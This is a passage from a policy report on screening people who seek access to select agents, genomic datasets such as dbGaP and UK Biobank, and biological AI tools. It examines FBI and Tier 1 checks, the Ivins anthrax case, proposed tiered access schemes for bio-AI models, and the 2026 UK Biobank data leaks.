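| 100% | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0.43% |

An outsider who saw only the last column could not tell a useless check from a perfect one. Approval under the 20% check is also weak evidence that someone is safe, because about 1 in 1,320 approved applicants has harmful intent, compared with about 1 in 1,060 applicants before screening. If this check catches each harmful applicant independently, there is a 41% chance that it misses all four.

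A more sensitive test would wrongly refuse more people. A psychological assessment that caught 80% of harmful applicants and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag about 211 harmless people here, and only about 1 in 67 of those flagged would be dangerous. Even that accuracy is probably optimistic. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, told the Secretary of Defense that physiology and neuroscience offered no useful way to predict targeted violence. *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the board recommended prevention and mitigation instead.

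The records check is still useful. It is fairly quick, applies the same minimum standard to universities and drug companies, and keeps out people whom Congress decided to exclude. It also gives the government a list of who has had access to which agents and where, which would help investigators after an attack and might deter someone considering one. But the government would need other evidence, such as later misconduct by people it had approved, to learn how well the check detects harmful intent.

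### Suitability checks for the most dangerous agents

Since HHS/CDC's rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), staff who work with Tier 1 agents have needed a second assessment. Tier 1 agents are the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe damage to the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. They include anthrax, Ebola virus, smallpox and plague, but not ricin. In 2024, 119 entities, just over half of all those registered, had registered for at least one Tier 1 agent.

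The institution runs this assessment itself, and must screen each person before granting access and monitor them afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) describes the insiders the assessment is meant to stop: an attacker who takes a research job to steal a select agent, a legitimate scientist who gives in to threats or manipulation, and someone who turns to misuse after a major life change.

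The guidance recommends a "whole person" assessment. An institution might verify degrees and previous jobs, and look at minor convictions and arrests that the FBI would disregard. It might also ask former colleagues about the applicant's honesty, judgement and emotional stability, and whether they would hire the applicant again. Context matters more here than in the FBI check. Applicants can gain credit for openly explaining an old offence, but trying to hide it counts against them. For supervisors, the institution may also examine complaints and how often their staff leave.

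The regulations require a procedure for assessing people before they get access, but the guidance only suggests references and interviews. It treats credit checks, drug tests and health evaluations as extras that an institution may already use. Two laboratories with the same anthrax strain could therefore examine the same scientist differently. A laboratory that hosts a visitor for short training can also rely on checks by the visitor's home institution.

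After granting access, the institution must have ways for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The guidance lists warning signs such as increasing withdrawal, unjustified anger, unauthorised work during off-hours, and experiments that don't match the person's official project. Everyone with approved access at a Tier 1 institution gets an annual briefing on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

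This can pick up changes that never reach a police database, but people have reasons to stay silent. A scientist who admits to a crisis may lose access and be unable to do their job. Colleagues may not want to damage someone's career over odd behaviour that probably has an innocent explanation. To make speaking up less risky, the guidance recommends confidential reporting, protection against reprisals, and a voluntary "opt out" that lets someone give up Tier 1 access for a while. The institution doesn't have to report these temporary absences to the government.

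Federal rules give people whom the FBI finds restricted a right of appeal, but let each institution decide whether people it finds unsuitable can appeal. The 18 restricted persons in the 2024 figures came only from the FBI check, so that number does not measure how many people institutions turned away under the Tier 1 rules.

### The anthrax letters as a test of screening

The anthrax letters that led to the FBI check are also the best-known case of suspected misuse by an approved scientist. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, had prepared and mailed the anthrax alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, when prosecutors were about to seek an indictment, so no jury heard the evidence. The department announced on 19 February 2010 that it was closing the case (National Research Council, *Review of the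 Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation*, 2011).

In July 2009, a federal judge authorised a panel to study Ivins' mental health and look for lessons that might prevent another attack. Its nine members examined investigative files and psychiatric records that the government had obtained by court order. In a report made public in March 2011, they concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011).

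The panel found that Ivins had a long psychiatric history, which he left out of his annual medical forms. He left some clues, but background investigators didn't follow them up. He had also signed several waivers of his medical privacy rights, as CBS News' *Panel* reported, so the investigators could have asked for the records. The panel's report, quoted in Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*, described the information about his disqualifying behaviour as "readily available in the medical record".

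One clue was a 1987 form on which Ivins had put question marks next to some of the questions. Accounts of the report also describe burglaries, a stolen laboratory notebook and an obsession with a college sorority. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a blog post critical of the panel, called it odd to examine the question marks only after so many years. They should have prompted a follow-up question at the time, but they were much easier to interpret once Ivins was the suspect in five deaths.

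These were failures of the Army's screening. The FBI did not begin security risk assessments until April 2003, so the letters are not evidence that those assessments failed. But the newer records check alone might well have missed the same signs. Psychiatric treatment isn't a bar without a commitment or formal finding, and neither is a burglary that never leads to a charge, so an analyst who searched every database correctly could still have approved someone with this history.

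The Tier 1 assessment would have had a better chance of flagging Ivins, because references or colleagues might have described behaviour that no database contained. But it depends partly on people reporting their own problems, and Ivins had left his off the forms. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* quotes the panel's chairman, psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, on Ivins' "ability to lead a parallel life". If family and friends didn't know about the obsessions, requiring colleagues to report them would not have helped much. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the panel recommended closer scrutiny of medical records and better training for background investigators. The Tier 1 guidance still leaves health evaluations optional.

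There is also a dispute about whether the panel was studying the right man. A National Research Council committee reviewed the scientific part of the investigation, including the analysis that linked the letters to a flask of anthrax spores at the Army institute. It found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The committee did not say that Ivins was innocent. Its doubts concerned only part of the case against him, because the council had not asked it to assess fingerprints, handwriting or psychological evidence.

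The behavioural panel thought Ivins' psychiatric history added considerable circumstantial evidence of guilt, but that inference is weaker than its findings about the missed records. Saathoff was a longtime FBI consultant, and the FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 towards the panel's expenses. He said the members had volunteered their time and that no government agency had altered the report. A critique in The Hospitalist warned that psychiatrists who take on two roles in an investigation can be biased, and noted that most of the panel's behavioural experts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists. Saathoff acknowledged that people very close to Ivins still believed he was innocent.

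The Army's screeners had permission to look at relevant medical records and did not pursue them, which would be a failure even if Ivins did not post the letters. But better screening would have prevented the attacks only if he was guilty, officials would have removed him from the laboratory, and he couldn't have obtained the spores some other way.

The panel may have been right about Ivins, but it started with a suspect and worked backwards. A screener has to start with thousands of scientists, some of whom have had psychiatric treatment, strange obsessions or serious personal problems and will never hurt anyone. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to build a profile of a bioterrorist from his case, and none of its members believed such a profile exists. The case is a good reason for screeners to follow up incomplete answers and use the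 records they are entitled to see. But they can't learn from it how many harmless scientists they would exclude if they treated each of Ivins' traits as disqualifying.

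## Approving institutions and purposes

Custodians of pathogens and health data usually also want an institution to take responsibility for the scientist, and a description of the planned work. Either can expose a problem that a criminal records check would miss, such as an employer that does no biology or a project that doesn't need the material.

### Three approval chains

| | Select agents | dbGaP | UK Biobank |
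|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The laboratory | A senior, permanent researcher | The institution, with named researchers |
| Who commits the institution | Responsible Official | Signing official | Whoever signs the transfer agreement |
| What reviewers check | Rooms, staff, agents and planned work | Planned use against the volunteers' consent | Record of health research, sanctions lists and purpose |
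| Site inspection before approval | Yes | No | No |
| What sets the terms | Certificate of registration | Data Use Certification | Material transfer agreement |
| Usual term | Three years | One year | Three years |

A select-agent laboratory receives a certificate after inspectors confirm its registration form and it meets all the other requirements. The certificate limits which agents the laboratory may hold and what it may do with them. Any change of plan requires an amendment. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments after review, about four for each registered entity. Of these, 551 revised an existing description of work and 126 added a new one. The amendments keep the programme informed about each laboratory's work, but they require a lot of paperwork.

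To request dbGaP data, a researcher describes the planned work and names any collaborators and an IT director. The researcher and the institution's signing official sign the Data Use Certification, which contains the terms of access, before the request goes to a data access committee of federal employees. According to NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), the application takes the researcher about 45 minutes and the signing official about 30. Half an hour is probably enough for the official to confirm that the applicant works at the institution and that the paperwork is in order, but it leaves little time to look into the project.

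Many rejections are unrelated to whether the applicant is trustworthy. NIH lists the most common reasons as an inadequate ethics approval letter, a research plan that conflicts with the limits on the data, and mistakes about personnel, such as applicants naming themselves as the signing official or giving a personal email address for the IT director. The committee may also ask for more information if a study could stigmatise a group of people.

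UK Biobank first approves the institution, which must have a record of legitimate health research and operate from an eligible country. Staff check that each researcher belongs to a recognised research organisation, and they use software to screen both institutions and individuals for sanctions. The institution then describes its project and confirms that the research is health-related and in the public interest. UK Biobank's epidemiology team and Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, review the project. Some applications also go to an ethics committee or a panel of participants. Finally, the institution signs the material transfer agreement, which it cannot negotiate.

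UK Biobank has become more flexible about the purposes it approves. In 2012 it gave researchers specific data to answer a specific question. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, it began to accept exploratory projects that used broader datasets. This suits genetics, because researchers often don't know in advance which genes matter. But a broader approved purpose makes it harder for a reviewer to say later that someone has gone beyond it.

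UK Biobank compares publications with the approved project, checks whether the authors include the registered researchers, and asks the institution to explain any mismatch. These checks can catch a project that has drifted into a new subject, but they are much less useful against someone who misuses the data and publishes nothing.

### What an institution adds, and where it fails

Approving an institution gives the provider an organization to hold liable. A researcher who breaks an agreement may have little money and may soon change jobs, but a university has assets, a reputation and other researchers who need access. After sellers advertised volunteers' records in 2026, UK Biobank banned the institutions involved as well as the investigators.

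Institutions also have local knowledge. A department head can easily find out whether an applicant works in the department, what the laboratory is equipped to do, and whether the project fits the rest of the applicant's research. An outside reviewer would struggle to learn any of this from an application form.

But the person who signs for the institution may not have this knowledge. At a large university, that person may never have met the applicant, let alone the students who will handle the data. In two of the 2026 cases, a postgraduate researcher and a temporary employee used colleagues' accounts. Both worked at approved hospitals, but neither was registered on the project, so UK Biobank had not vetted them.

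Every institution on a UK Biobank project must confirm once a year that everyone with access is registered and that it is complying with the agreement. A hospital can confirm this in good faith without knowing that a student has borrowed a login. About 700 institutions have also failed, despite reminders, to confirm that they deleted downloaded data after their agreements expired. Some may have deleted the files and ignored the form, but UK Biobank can't tell which ones.

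The threat of a ban should encourage institutions to supervise people better, but a ban also punishes researchers who did nothing wrong, so a provider may hesitate to impose one on a large university. Institutions may also not know exactly what their duties are. *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (Randolph, 2026) reports that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to clarify institutions' role in managing controlled-access data.

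### The "race science" group and UK Biobank

In October 2023, Hope Not Hate, an anti-racism group, secretly filmed members of a network that promotes racist pseudoscience. A year later, the Guardian article *'Race science' group obtained vast cache of UK health data, footage suggests* (Burgis, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) reported that the members had discussed UK Biobank data they claimed to have accessed. UK Biobank had blacklisted some of them because they were not "bona fide" academics, but the footage suggested they might have got around its controls. *Inquiry into whether 'race science' group accessed genetic data* (Pegg, Devlin and Burgis) identified the group as the Human Diversity Foundation, whose research purports to prove fundamental differences between races.

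UK Biobank rejected the story on the day it appeared and dismissed the claims as unfounded in *A message to our participants* (2024). Its chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, said an investigation had found no evidence that data was available to unapproved researchers, as reported in Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024).

*Biobank* (2025), a hostile blog post by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, accuses UK Biobank of failing to notice that an applicant was a group of eugenicists. It also criticises UK Biobank's chief scientist for praising the organisation's system for sending data to applicants in "weeks and days", which the campaigners saw as a sign of lax vetting.

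The public evidence doesn't settle what happened. People talking to a supposed sympathiser may exaggerate, and the group might have had published summary statistics rather than participant-level data. But when Hope Not Hate filmed them, UK Biobank still let approved researchers download data and had no way to monitor the copies. Its investigation could easily have missed a file that one researcher passed privately to another.

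If the group did get the data, the blacklist may still have worked as designed. A blacklisted person needs only one willing collaborator at an accepted university, and if that collaborator passes on the files, the failure is leakage. UK Biobank may also have approved a project that sounded like ordinary health research from a member of the group it didn't recognise, which would be a false acceptance. Reviewers can't reject every study of ancestry to prevent this, because many diseases and drug reactions vary with ancestry.

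### Two proposals for biological AI tools

Two papers published in early 2026 propose ways to vet the users of biological AI tools. Suppose a postdoctoral virologist at a small university wants to predict which mutations would make a vaccine less effective. The best model for this was trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, and the developer tested its predictions in new laboratory experiments.

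Feldman and colleagues would have the virologist apply through the university. The university confirms the virologist's identity and role, decides whether the purpose is legitimate, and vouches for the request. The developer keeps a list of institutions whose approvals it accepts. To get on the list, a university might need a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a good record of compliance. The developer can set stricter requirements for riskier models, so a small university might qualify for a basic protein model but not for the one the virologist wants. The developer also excludes anyone on certain government lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.

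If the university qualifies, the virologist gets access, but the developer monitors use in two ways. Software screens each output, and the developer may freeze flagged outputs until a reviewer has compared them with the declared vaccine project. The developer also looks for patterns over time, such as repeated alerts or use that doesn't match the stated research. If enough of these signals accumulate, a person reviews the case and decides whether to suspend access.

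If the university repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble, all its researchers could lose access. Feldman and colleagues also want developers to share lists of banned users and institutions, so that a user banned by one company can't move to another. Sharing the lists would make a ban a much stronger deterrent but also make a mistaken ban much more harmful. They would leave the appeals process to each developer.

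The scheme depends on universities knowing what their researchers are doing, and UK Biobank's experience suggests they may not always know. Feldman and colleagues accept that an institution can see only some of how people use a model, so they give the developer a separate duty to monitor use. They also accept that a well-resourced government could set up a front institution. The guarantor would then be part of the deception, and the developer would have to discover it alone.

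The other proposal comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk and matches the checks to the level. Carter and Butchello developed the framework through interviews and a workshop with specialists in AI, biology and biosecurity.

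| Risk level | Example of a tool | To use it on the developer's servers | To download the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No check | No check |
| 2. Low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | No check | Contact details and a relevant affiliation |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Contact details and a relevant affiliation | Also a stronger identity check, a link to the scientific community and a reason for access |
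| 4. High | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | The same checks as for downloading a level 3 tool | Also proof of a specific project that needs the tool |

Above level 1, a user who accepts hosted access faces the checks required for a download one level lower, because someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. Hosted access also helps users who lack the computers or skill to run the model themselves.

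The virologist's model is at level 4. To use it on the developer's servers, the virologist would give a university email address and perhaps show a government ID or join a video call. The developer would also check for publications or conference talks, and for completion of a training course on misuse if one existed. To download the model, the virologist would also have to document the project, for example with a grant award or evidence that the university oversees the work. The developer might also call a colleague who knows about the project. The licence would forbid the virologist from sharing the model.

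In this framework, the university supplies evidence about the virologist but does not have to guarantee good conduct. If the virologist leaves to work independently, Feldman and colleagues' scheme would require a new institution as sponsor. Carter and Butchello would let the developer consider membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation instead, although an independent researcher might still find it hard to document a project well enough to download a level 4 model.

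The NTI checks are similar to those DNA synthesis companies already carry out on their customers. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, these companies often go further than level 4 and ask an institution's biosafety officer to sign. Carter and Butchello consider lighter checks reasonable for software because a digital design is not yet a physical sample.

A level 2 check could be a simple registration form, but levels 3 and 4 require paying trained staff for as long as the tool is available. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would vet users for many developers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic praises the framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Promotion committees have only recently begun to reward researchers for releasing open-source software, and most would give little credit for a restricted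 release that also costs money to maintain.

### How many applicants wait or fail

Neither proposal includes a trial, so the best available evidence on refusals and delays is from the older systems. One early dbGaP committee, set up in 2007 to handle data from six genetic studies, approved 749 of the 945 requests it received through 2011, or 79%, according to *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data*. Across all its committees, NIH approved 20,272 of 30,374 requests, or 67%, in the early years of its data-sharing policies.

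The share of researchers who never got data may be smaller than the third of requests that had no approval, because rejected applicants can correct their requests and resubmit them. Suppose that 100 people apply, the committee approves 50 immediately, and the other 50 fix a mistake and succeed the second time. If NIH counts each attempt separately, it will record 150 requests and 100 approvals, an approval rate of 67%, although everyone eventually got the data. The same rate could also mean that each person applied once and a third of them never got access. NIH may also have counted requests that were still under review.

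Some refusals are correct. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that the National Cancer Institute approved 93% and 89% of requests for two US cancer-screening datasets between 2012 and 2016. The main reason for refusal was that the data couldn't answer the researcher's question, and such a refusal might save the applicant time. To measure false refusals, a provider would need to follow up with rejected applicants, or have a second panel review a sample of rejections without knowing the first decision.

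Waiting times are easier to measure, but they depend on when the measurement starts. The early dbGaP committee's median time from receiving a request to approving it fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 in 2011. Applicants report much longer waits. Of 80 dbGaP users who answered a 2014 survey in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 30 said their first application took less than three months from start to data, and another 30 said three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, an account from the University of California, Santa Cruz, gives an average of two to three months for a straightforward application and up to six for a complicated one.

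These figures come from different people and years, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. But much of the extra time probably passes before the committee sees the request. At Santa Cruz, the university's lawyers had to review applications and contracts. An institution that takes its role as guarantor seriously will want to read what it signs, so some of this delay comes from having a guarantor.

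*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports more recent evidence from a 2022 survey of 35 members of data access committees around the world. Thirty-six percent said their committee usually decided within a week, but 27% said it took at least a month. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete application, cited by 71% of respondents. Thirty-four percent cited verifying the researcher's identity and credentials, and 23% cited checking whether the institution was legitimate. For most respondents, committee service was not a formal part of their job.

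Long delays are more likely when a study combines data from several sources, because the project can't start until the slowest committee has replied. If each committee had an independent 27% chance of taking a month or more, a researcher who applied to four of them would have a 72% chance of waiting at least that long. The survey was small and some of its respondents were volunteers, so the true figure could be quite different.

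Laboratories can wait much longer to register for select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program reviewed 15 new applications in 2024, 12 of which had arrived in earlier years. Two dated from 2019. The programme approved one of them in 2024 and the other was withdrawn, both after at least four years. Two applications from 2022 and two from 2023 were still under review at the end of 2024. However, the programme approved one of the three applications that arrived in 2024 within the same year.

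Of the 15, seven succeeded, two were withdrawn, six remained open and none was formally refused. The programme's annual report gives no reasons for the long waits, and some applicants may have needed years to build or repair a secure laboratory. But a laboratory that gives up after several years is left without access, just as if it had been refused, and isn't counted as a refusal.

### Who is left out

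Approval rates also omit people who cannot apply. An independent researcher has no signing official for dbGaP, no recognised organisation for UK Biobank and usually no laboratory to register for select agents. These rules make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they exclude people based on their employment rather than their conduct.

Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone outside cutting-edge research, with no institution behind them, to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. They rely on sponsorship to give access to outsiders who do have a reason. But a university that sponsors an outsider risks its own access and may gain very little, so a cautious university will probably refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a sign that the person may be risky, but it could just as easily mean that the person doesn't know anyone at a university.

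Small firms and poorer institutions may qualify in principle but struggle with the cost. Since 2025, NIH has required dbGaP users to keep the data on systems that meet a detailed US government security standard, NIST SP 800-171. *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, a page for researchers at the University of California, San Diego, says the university cannot approve a request until the applicant's systems comply. A start-up with five employees lacks the IT department that a large university can ask for help, so it may have to buy a compliant service or do without the data.

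UK Biobank requires institutions to have a record of health research before it will approve them, so new institutions have to build that record with other data first. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised a similar concern, that tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They wanted more flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to make the decision.

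Flexibility makes the reviewer's job harder, because a new institute with a basic website and few publications could be a front or a real laboratory in a poor country. A stricter rule would keep out the front but also the real laboratory, and a looser one might admit both. The reviewer could call a known scientist nearby or ask for details of the work, but this takes time and still may not give a clear answer.

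Some eligible scientists might not apply. One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers may not want to identify themselves because their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. International users might also be reluctant to register with a platform run by the US government.

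## What an approved user can take away

Once a provider approves a user, the harm that user can do depends largely on what they can copy. UK Biobank has tightened its limits on copying since 2012, but some of its data have still got out through theft and a long series of accidents.

### From downloads to a platform

In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins (2026) told volunteers that UK Biobank relied on downloads at first because they were then the standard method and the only feasible one. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received data this way.

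UK Biobank needed the platform because the whole genomes of its 500,000 volunteers would fill petabytes (millions of gigabytes), far too much to send to every user. In 2019 Wellcome, a medical research charity, committed £20 million to the platform as part of the plan to sequence those genomes. Four companies that were helping to pay for the sequencing got access in late 2020, and UK Biobank opened the platform to all its researchers in September 2021. Nobody could download the whole genomes, but researchers could still download most other data, including questionnaire answers and health outcomes. Someone could therefore work on the secure platform and keep a copy of the same volunteers' medical histories on a university server.

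In May 2024 UK Biobank decided that new projects would use only the platform. It told researchers that the data were growing in size and complexity, and that it wanted more secure control. By the end of August, researchers could no longer download the original files from any workspace, including thousands set up under the old rules. About 3,000 projects already had copies and could keep them until the projects ended. Imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created a process for exemptions.

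In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley strongly criticise UK Biobank's attitude to privacy, but they call the end of direct downloads a step towards the layered protection they want. Ending downloads made casual copying harder but didn't stop a user who was willing to disguise the data.

### How records could leave as results

Researchers have to take tables and charts off the platform to publish their papers. UK Biobank therefore blocked downloads of the files it supplied but let researchers download files they had made themselves.

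Suppose a researcher opens a table with one row for each volunteer, deletes a few columns, renames the others and saves the result as a new file. The download block applies only to the original table. The new file counts as the researcher's own work, so the researcher can download it as easily as a chart. UK Biobank's rules forbade this and its compulsory training covered researchers' obligations, but no software checked whether the file contained averages or individual volunteers' records.

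The company that runs the platform watched for suspicious activity, such as unusual downloads, and reported it to UK Biobank. These alerts came after the event, so they could help identify a culprit but could not bring the file back.

UK Biobank knew that it needed an output check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep volunteers' GP records off the platform until it had one. Hospital diagnoses and other health data remained available without a check. In March 2026, a month before the sale came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as running "seemingly without output checking".

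Cost was one reason for the delay. UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It chose to develop an automated system instead, spent much of 2025 on the specification and invited bids in February 2026. In the design, a holding area receives every file that a researcher wants to take out, and an AI-based "decision engine" then checks whether the file contains participant-level data, which should leave fewer files for people to review. UK Biobank expected to finish the holding area by November 2026 and the decision engine between April and June 2027.

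A checker should easily be able to tell whole tables of records from broad averages. Results about small groups are harder to classify, because a table that shows one person with a rare disease in one district is nearly a record of that person. UK Biobank already advises researchers to leave very small counts out of their publications and round the rest, and it wants at least 100 volunteers behind each figure in an online results browser. A checker could apply similar rules to outgoing files.

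Trained AI models are even harder to review. The Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participant-level data to reproduce those data. A reviewer could not spot this risk by opening the file of weights, the numbers a model learns during training, because they look nothing like medical records. The reviewer would have to test the model for memorised records, which takes much longer, or refuse to release it.

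UK Biobank closed the platform after the sale and planned to reopen it in stages from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, warned researchers that they could not download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and the automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that similar controls will stop uploads from untrusted sources.

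The September date slipped. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform met its security requirements. Collins also said that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. By December a staged reopening had begun or was about to. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about how to use the new platform and what they can export from it.

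### The April 2026 listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, probably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for sales between individuals. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer participant-level data. UK Biobank compared samples from these three with its own systems, confirmed that the data was genuine and worked out which projects had received it.

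One seller advertised records on all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots of records that matched a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead investigator then reported that a postgraduate researcher who was not registered on the project had admitted using a registered colleague's login, exporting the data and offering them for sale.

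A vaguer listing did not indicate where its data came from, so UK Biobank asked a contractor to obtain a sample. The sample contained a limited set of health outcomes and matched a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead investigator there said a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account to export the data and had then listed them. The employee was not registered on the project either.

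The remaining listing is still unexplained. It described code for extracting protein measurements and included a screenshot with some of the pseudonymous identifiers that UK Biobank issues in place of names. These identifiers matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Beijing investigator contacted the seller, examined the dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank analysed a copy and agreed. It had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital with three collaborating institutions.

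The advertisement displayed identifiers from a Beijing project, but the dataset came from a Shanghai one. The seller might have had material from both, or might have taken the screenshot from someone else to make the listing look convincing. The Oversight Committee had no clear explanation when it reported in June, and UK Biobank had not identified who exported either set of data.

A separate tip on 25 April concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. The informant supplied chat records and a sample dataset, which UK Biobank could not conclusively link to any project. It did find a screenshot from a Soochow University project in the company's public training materials. A screenshot is a much smaller leak than a file on half a million people, but UK Biobank was still investigating whether the company handled or passed on anything more.

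UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the three listings. This is plausible, since Alibaba removed them quickly, but it would be hard to confirm because Xianyu carries only the advertisement and sellers deliver the goods some other way. Some of these listings mentioned a cloud storage service. At least the Tongji seller could deliver what was advertised, since UK Biobank's contractor obtained real participant-level data from that listing.

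### What rests on the hospitals' word

UK Biobank itself confirmed that the data were genuine and identified which projects had received them. It learned nearly everything else from the institutions under investigation, and the Oversight Committee warns that it had little opportunity to verify their accounts.

| Institution | What UK Biobank matched itself | What rests on the institution's word |
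|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records in the seller's screenshots | An unregistered postgraduate used a colleague's login, exported and listed the data, and had to delete them afterwards |
| Tongji Hospital | Records in the sample that the contractor obtained | An unregistered temporary employee used a researcher's account; a search of storage devices found no other copies |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital | Identifiers in the listing's screenshot, and the Shanghai origin of the dataset | The dataset that its investigator examined was the one the seller was offering |

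The explanations from Second Xiangya and Tongji are similar and may well be true. Neither is flattering, since both involve a failure to protect a login. But a hospital facing a ban has reason to say that a junior outsider acted alone. It is also unclear whether the registered researchers lent their logins or had their passwords stolen. UK Biobank has since added a second login step, which mainly helps against theft.

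How the data got out is uncertain too. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered participant-level data and exported them from the platform as results. But the Second Xiangya project had been running for several years and held older downloads on its own computers, which a dishonest colleague could have copied without using the platform. In the Beijing and Shanghai case, nobody has confessed to exporting data.

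Platform logs could settle some of this. UK Biobank has begun reviewing archived logs going back to mid-2024, although they may be incomplete. A large download from the right account shortly before a listing appeared would support the hospital's explanation of how the data got out, but it wouldn't show who was using the account. The Oversight Committee had no information about the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit.

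### Data attached to published code

Researchers have accidentally exposed UK Biobank data far more often than anyone is known to have offered it for sale. Many journals ask scientists to publish the code behind an analysis so that others can check it, and most scientists put it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A researcher's project folder may contain the data and some saved results as well as the code. If the researcher uploads the whole folder, the volunteers' records become public too.

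Collins says UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022, had the researcher remove the data and reminded everyone else of the rules. More cases followed as more journals encouraged authors to share code. UK Biobank now requires researchers to run their code through a checking tool before publishing it and searches code websites every day for anything they missed.

In March 2026 a Guardian investigation, which Rocher and Morley summarise, found that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices demanding that GitHub take data down. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 volunteers. In April, Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, published a count of 110 takedown notices covering 197 repositories (online project folders) belonging to 170 developers. After the Oversight Committee reported in June, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction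 to the Oversight Committee report into data security* (2026) quoted Rocher as saying that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year".

These totals measure different things. A single notice can cover several repositories. One careless upload can also become many repositories as other people copy it, so there may be fewer original mistakes than repositories. There could also be more, because the totals include only exposures that somebody noticed, and searchers may have missed many.

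UK Biobank had never approved some of the 170 developers. They might have copied an approved researcher's repository without realising what was in it, or received the files from a collaborator. They had not gone through UK Biobank's vetting or training, and investigators would not have found them through its list of registered users.

Removal is also often incomplete. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, so a researcher who deletes a data file from the latest version may leave it in the history. Other people may already have downloaded the project. UK Biobank has also had to look for its data on other sites, including Software Heritage, an archive that keeps copies of public code even after the original is deleted.

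The Oversight Committee expects the problem to disappear once the data exist only on the platform, since a researcher would have no local data to upload by mistake. This is probably right for whole data files, but code written on the platform could still carry a few volunteers' records in its saved results, for example if the researcher printed the first ten rows to check that a table had loaded. The planned output check would need to inspect code as well as tables to catch this.

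### Copies beyond recall

The platform can't do much about data that researchers downloaded years ago. UK Biobank says it allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before August 2024. About 700 institutions have yet to confirm deletion, and about 200 hold exemptions from the download ban, most of which run to the end of 2026. Others may have taken participant-level data off the platform in breach of the policy, but UK Biobank doesn't estimate how many.

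The Oversight Committee doesn't explain how these groups overlap, so readers can't work out what share of institutions has failed to confirm deletion. A single university might have an expired project with no confirmation, a current project with old downloads, and an exemption for brain scans.

Some of the remaining copies are legitimate. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running, and the last of them will end by April 2027. Their researchers must then delete the data and confirm that they have.

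A confirmation of deletion doesn't prove that the data are gone, though the material transfer agreement lets UK Biobank audit it. An auditor can inspect the server where the data were supposed to be stored, but would find it much harder to rule out copies on a backup, a former student's laptop or a memory stick. The people who made those copies may have left the institution years ago.

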